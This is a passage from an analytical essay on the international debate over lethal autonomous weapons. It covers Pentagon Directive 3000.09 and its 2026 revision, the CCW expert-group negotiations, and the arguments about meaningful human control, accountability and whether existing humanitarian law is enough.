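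Outsiders have few ways to check which weapons have gone through the process. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which ones had. Congress has since required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must also notify Congress of any waiver and report any change to the directive within 30 days.

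On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the rapid development of AI as a reason, and its wider aim is to speed up military use of the technology. It requires AI systems to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. The memorandum does not mention the judgment standard, so the standard has not been repealed, but there is no guarantee that it will be kept.

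A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a quick revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks (Gallego 2026).

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official responded to concerns about the policy by saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is misleading if it means a person must approve each target. The 2023 directive does not use the phrase, and it explicitly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The American delegation described the policy more accurately in 2018.

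The Pentagon missed the President's deadline for publishing a new version, though it may not have intended to publish one. In late September, drawing on the *Washington Post*, 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the revision was under way but the government had not released a new text.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more unmanned weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which officials want in operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Many of its drones may be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 rules, any that choose their own targets would need senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied.

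## How other governments and campaigners answered

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to control each attack, not just set the weapon's task in advance. When the April 2018 session opened, *Time is running out* (Wareham, 2018) urged governments to require human control over "individual attacks" and to prohibit weapons that operate without it. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the group in August that requiring such control "is effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control". The United States therefore had good reason to treat the phrase "meaningful human control" as a proposal for a ban.

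The International Committee of the Red Cross reached a similar position in an April 2018 ethics paper. It was mainly worried that if software decided to use force, people would lose agency in those decisions, moral responsibility would become too diffuse, and victims would lose their dignity. It thought these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might even limit those that target objects if destroying the objects endangers people. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, published the paper's summary.

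The ICRC also wanted a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. The United States cared about intention too, but thought a general intention could be enough, such as destroying any tank that enters a mountain pass. The ICRC (2019) said that to supervise an autonomous system, a person needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a communication link.

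The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, published guidelines on human control during the same April session. The guidelines require the person who starts an attack to understand the situation around the target at that moment, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. At a side event covered in Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, ICRAC's Noel Sharkey warned that people given only a short time to veto a machine's choice tend to accept it, and the experiments on automation bias support his concern.

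Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, warned delegates that human intervention at the "trigger pull" would not eliminate the risks, according to CNA (2018), the research organisation where he worked. His view is close to the American emphasis on design, testing and training. It is also compatible with a broad version of human control, such as Mexico's, which covers every stage from development to use.

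### Where governments stood

Wareham counted 26 governments in favour of a ban by the end of the April 2018 session, up from 22 at the start. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti were the new ones. Bolivia, Ecuador and Zimbabwe, which are among the 26, are not on the list of the 84 countries that attended. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law. About two dozen others, mostly European, saw no need for it yet.

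Estimates of support for a treaty varied widely. Wareham listed 32 governments that wanted new law, including the 26 that wanted a ban, while Human Rights Watch counted more than 100. The difference probably comes from joint statements by the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of African states, which had both called for a binding instrument. The campaign was still asking their members to confirm this individually.

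China supported only a narrow ban. It wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Pytlak (2018) reported in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* that China also thought the definition should include total autonomy, the impossibility of switching the weapon off, indiscriminate effects and the ability to evolve by itself. Few armies would want such a weapon, and IHL already forbids indiscriminate ones. China could support this ban and still build almost any autonomous weapon it was likely to need.

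Governments that opposed a treaty had different reasons. According to Lawfare, the United States based its position on examples of past technology that had protected civilians, whereas Britain doubted that lethal autonomous weapons would ever exist. France rejected a treaty but joined Germany in proposing a political declaration. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) lists Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the governments that were blocking anything beyond further discussion by the end of August.

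Ray Acheson wrote many of Reaching Critical Will's daily reports from the talks. The reports are among the most detailed public accounts of the debates, but they are openly pro-ban, and the "vast majority" they describe often included governments that wanted quite different rules from one another.

### Replies to the American papers

Few people replied directly to the American papers. Governments argued against the positions in them but seem rarely, if ever, to have named the papers in their statements.

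Acheson (2018) gave the most detailed reply, in *Effectuating our intention*, three days after the date on the human-machine paper. Her title mocks the American statement that machines should help "effectuate the intention" of commanders and operators. Acheson objected that the United States was relying on engineering, testing and training to make weapons behave as expected, even though programmers warned that nobody fully understands complex software. The American paper presented testing as a way to reduce errors, so the disagreement is about how many errors are tolerable and whether to compare the weapons with a perfect weapon or with the soldiers and shells they would replace.

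Acheson also argued that talk of cleaner, more efficient war treats a human problem as a technical one, a practice ICRAC's Elke Schwarz called "tech-washing". Acheson suspected that the real motive was to kill from a distance without risking one's own soldiers. Such a motive would not show that the weapons harm more civilians, and it could exist alongside a humanitarian one. In its benefits paper, the United States said openly that it wanted more effective weapons.

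The benefits paper received a shorter reply in June 2019, when Wareham delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The campaign listed the paper alongside Russian and Australian ones as a sign that military powers were becoming bolder about the advantages of such weapons, but it did not discuss what the American paper said about those advantages.

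Neither reply mentioned that most of the American examples leave the choice of target to a person, or that the CBU-105 has a poor record. These were probably the strongest available criticisms of the benefits paper. Campaigners may have ignored them because they objected to machines killing people no matter how accurate the machines were.

Governments argued about the idea of benefits when they negotiated the 2018 conclusions. Australia wanted more about them in the draft, while Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico repeatedly objected to any mention. The objectors got the word "benefits" removed, but the agreed conclusions include the principle about using these technologies to uphold IHL, which preserves much of the US idea.

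Like the United States, Britain and Russia saw potential benefits in autonomous weapons. Acheson (2019), in *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, reported that Britain expected them to decide more accurately than people and to use less force, and that Russia thought they could reduce the effects of human failings. Liz O'Sullivan, a technology worker who spoke at a campaign event that week, replied that people would be unable to predict or respond to such fast decisions in real time.

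### How much human involvement is enough

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* cites the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" among policies it considers insufficient. The requirement's weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a government could decide that the appropriate level for a particular weapon is none once someone has switched it on.

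The United States accepted that consequence for weapons such as guns that shoot down missiles. In its view, the limits come from the law of war, testing and review, not from the word "appropriate".

The American delegation called meaningful human control "divisive", and supporters did disagree about what it required. Japan wrote in 2019 that there was "an effective consensus" that such control was essential. Acheson (2018), in *Human control for human rights*, reported that Japan would let a machine select targets as long as a person initiated the attack, while others wanted people to do both the selecting and the initiating. Australia seemed to think that human design, testing and rules of engagement could be enough control. Pytlak (2018), in *One coin, two sides*, noted that the African Group thought the label mattered less than its meaning.

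The Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) reproduces a table in which the chair collected the competing phrases for delegates. The table lists four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (including "meaningful", "appropriate" and "minimum level of") and eight nouns (including "control" and "judgment"), giving 192 possible standards.

An anti-tank artillery round that delegations discussed in 2018 shows why the choice matters. The round releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. A munition fires if it finds a target and otherwise destroys itself. A person chooses only the area, and nobody can call the munitions back after release. According to the United Nations report, the weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries.

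This weapon fails the test if control means choosing the individual target, but passes if choosing a small area at a particular time is enough. Many of the weapons the United States wanted to protect might then pass too. The campaign's demand for control over "individual attacks" does not settle the question, because governments can disagree about whether one attack means one vehicle or everything in the area. Whatever term a treaty used, it would need to set limits on area, time and type of target.

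### Whether machines may choose human targets

Many campaigners object mainly on moral grounds. In its April statement, the campaign fundamentally objected to letting machines take human life in war, policing or border control. Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, argued that law and morality both prohibit delegating the authority to kill to machines (Acheson 2018, *A simple premise*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

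Human Rights Watch also based a legal argument on this moral objection. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and appears in several treaties on war, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch thinks fully autonomous weapons fail this test. The clause is a weak basis for a ban by itself, because governments disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal and how to measure public conscience.

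Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela, who taught robotics at the US military academy at West Point, gave the American answer to an expert panel in August 2018. He said that a weapon must carry out human intentions and that people do not delegate decisions on the use of force to it. He added that if autonomy brought humanitarian benefits and better compliance with the law, using it would be more ethical than not using it.

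Better data could not settle this disagreement, because people who think death by algorithm violates a person's dignity will not change their minds if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Those who care mainly about the number of civilian deaths will find it strange to forbid the more accurate weapon. But people who make the dignity argument have to explain why it is more respectful to kill someone with a shell that lands blindly in a trench, or with a mine that kills whoever steps on it. They could answer that those weapons are bad too, and that most governments have already banned anti-personnel mines.

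A ban limited to weapons that target people would avoid part of the dispute, because most of the American papers' examples of weapons that choose targets are aimed at rockets, radars and armoured vehicles. Sweden saw value in distinguishing weapons aimed at people from those aimed at objects. When Russia and South Korea raised the distinction in 2019, Acheson dismissed it as a distraction, pointing out that a machine built to destroy an object still kills the people in or near it. A tank, for example, has a crew. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still protect many, especially those on foot whom a sensor might mistake for fighters.

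### Who answers for mistakes

Everyone at the talks agreed that people must remain accountable. Human Rights Watch had warned before the American papers that it would be hard to hold people legally responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon did (*Human Rights Watch, 2016*). The United States replied that responsibility stays with the people who use the machines.

In August 2018, Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, pointed out that if a weapon can start an attack by itself, its user is uncertain where, when and what it will attack. This uncertainty makes it harder for the user to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution beforehand, and harder to blame the user fairly afterwards.

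Both sides had useful partial answers to the problem of accountability. Delegations suggested that accountability might require a weapon's actions to be "recordable, auditable or explainable", and the United States proposed automatic logs in 2019. Investigators can use a log to see which sensor reading triggered an attack and what the commander knew, but a log cannot make anybody guilty. A treaty could reduce the problem by keeping weapons within limits that make them more predictable, or by making governments pay for the harm regardless of fault.

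### Whether existing law is enough

The United States (2019) called the rules of IHL a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. Together with Russia, it recommended an approach that *New law needed now* (Acheson 2018) summarised as "apply and comply". Ayman Sorour, of the non-governmental organisation Protection, replied that some of the states calling existing law sufficient had violated it in recent wars in Syria and Yemen. His point is a good reason to distrust those states' assurances, but it is a poor argument for a treaty because they might violate that too.

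The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) had a better argument from history. Governments negotiated treaties against biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions because the general rules protecting civilians had not been enough. The CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies used it. A specific ban is also easier to apply, because a soldier can tell whether a weapon is a mine much more easily than whether an attack is disproportionate. But autonomous weapons are harder to define than blinding lasers, which drafters can define by what they are designed to do. Autonomy is a feature of many different weapons, including defensive ones that few people want to ban.

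Much of the American case depended on national legal reviews of new weapons, which Britain thought sufficient and Pakistan did not. Dörmann said that reviews must help ensure human control but do not amount to it. He listed several difficulties, including deciding when a modified weapon needs a new review and how to test a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain. Few governments publish their reviews, so outsiders can't judge their quality. Governments also review weapons against existing rules, so the reviews can't resolve the objection that those rules lack a necessary limit.

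IHL also applies only in armed conflict. Police or border guards could use the same technology in peacetime, when human rights law places much stricter limits on killing. According to Acheson, the United States and Russia argued in August 2018 that human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted that the conclusions mention human rights. The American papers are about war and offer little guidance on policing.

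### What the group wrote down

The chair's April 2018 summary adopted neither side's preferred standard. It affirmed the importance of "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement" and said that both meaningful human control and human judgment needed more clarification. The chair then revised the summary for the full-year report, with some changes favouring one side and some the other.

| April 2018 summary | Summary in the 2018 report |
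|---|---|
| A weapon "must possess the capability of distinction and proportionality" | Weapons must "have the capacity to be used in accordance with IHL" |
| An underwater vessel under development "would lead to greater compliance with IHL" | It "could lead to greater compliance with IHL" |
| No statement about how many delegations considered control legally necessary | "Many delegations" considered control, particularly over critical functions, necessary for compliance with IHL |

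The first change matches the American view that people, not weapons, must make legal judgments. The second makes a claim about humanitarian benefits more cautious, and the third strengthens the record of support for human control. The summary does not credit any of the changes to a particular government.

In 2019 the group turned its ten "possible guiding principles" into eleven guiding principles. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign organisation, noted that the only addition was a new paragraph (c). Under this paragraph, human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. That is close to the American argument that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. The paragraph does not mention "control" or "judgment".

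The principle on using technology to uphold IHL remained unchanged, though it contains no claim that autonomous weapons reduce civilian harm. The group adopted its 2019 report just after 3 a.m. on 22 August. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, called it disappointing. France and Germany were more positive and presented the principles as a political declaration, a description that Article 36 criticised.

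The group agreed on more practical limits in its May 2023 report, which said that governments should, when necessary, restrict the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The American paper of 2019 had left these limits to commanders. The words "when necessary" still leave governments a lot of discretion. The parties then asked the group to draft elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

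The earlier disputes continued over the group's text of September 2026. Xinhua, again relaying the *Washington Post*, reported that the United States and Russia got safeguards removed from it. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and has an interest in criticising Washington, but the reporting came from an American newspaper.

In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. It did not decide whether the instrument would be a binding protocol, like the one on blinding lasers, or a political declaration.
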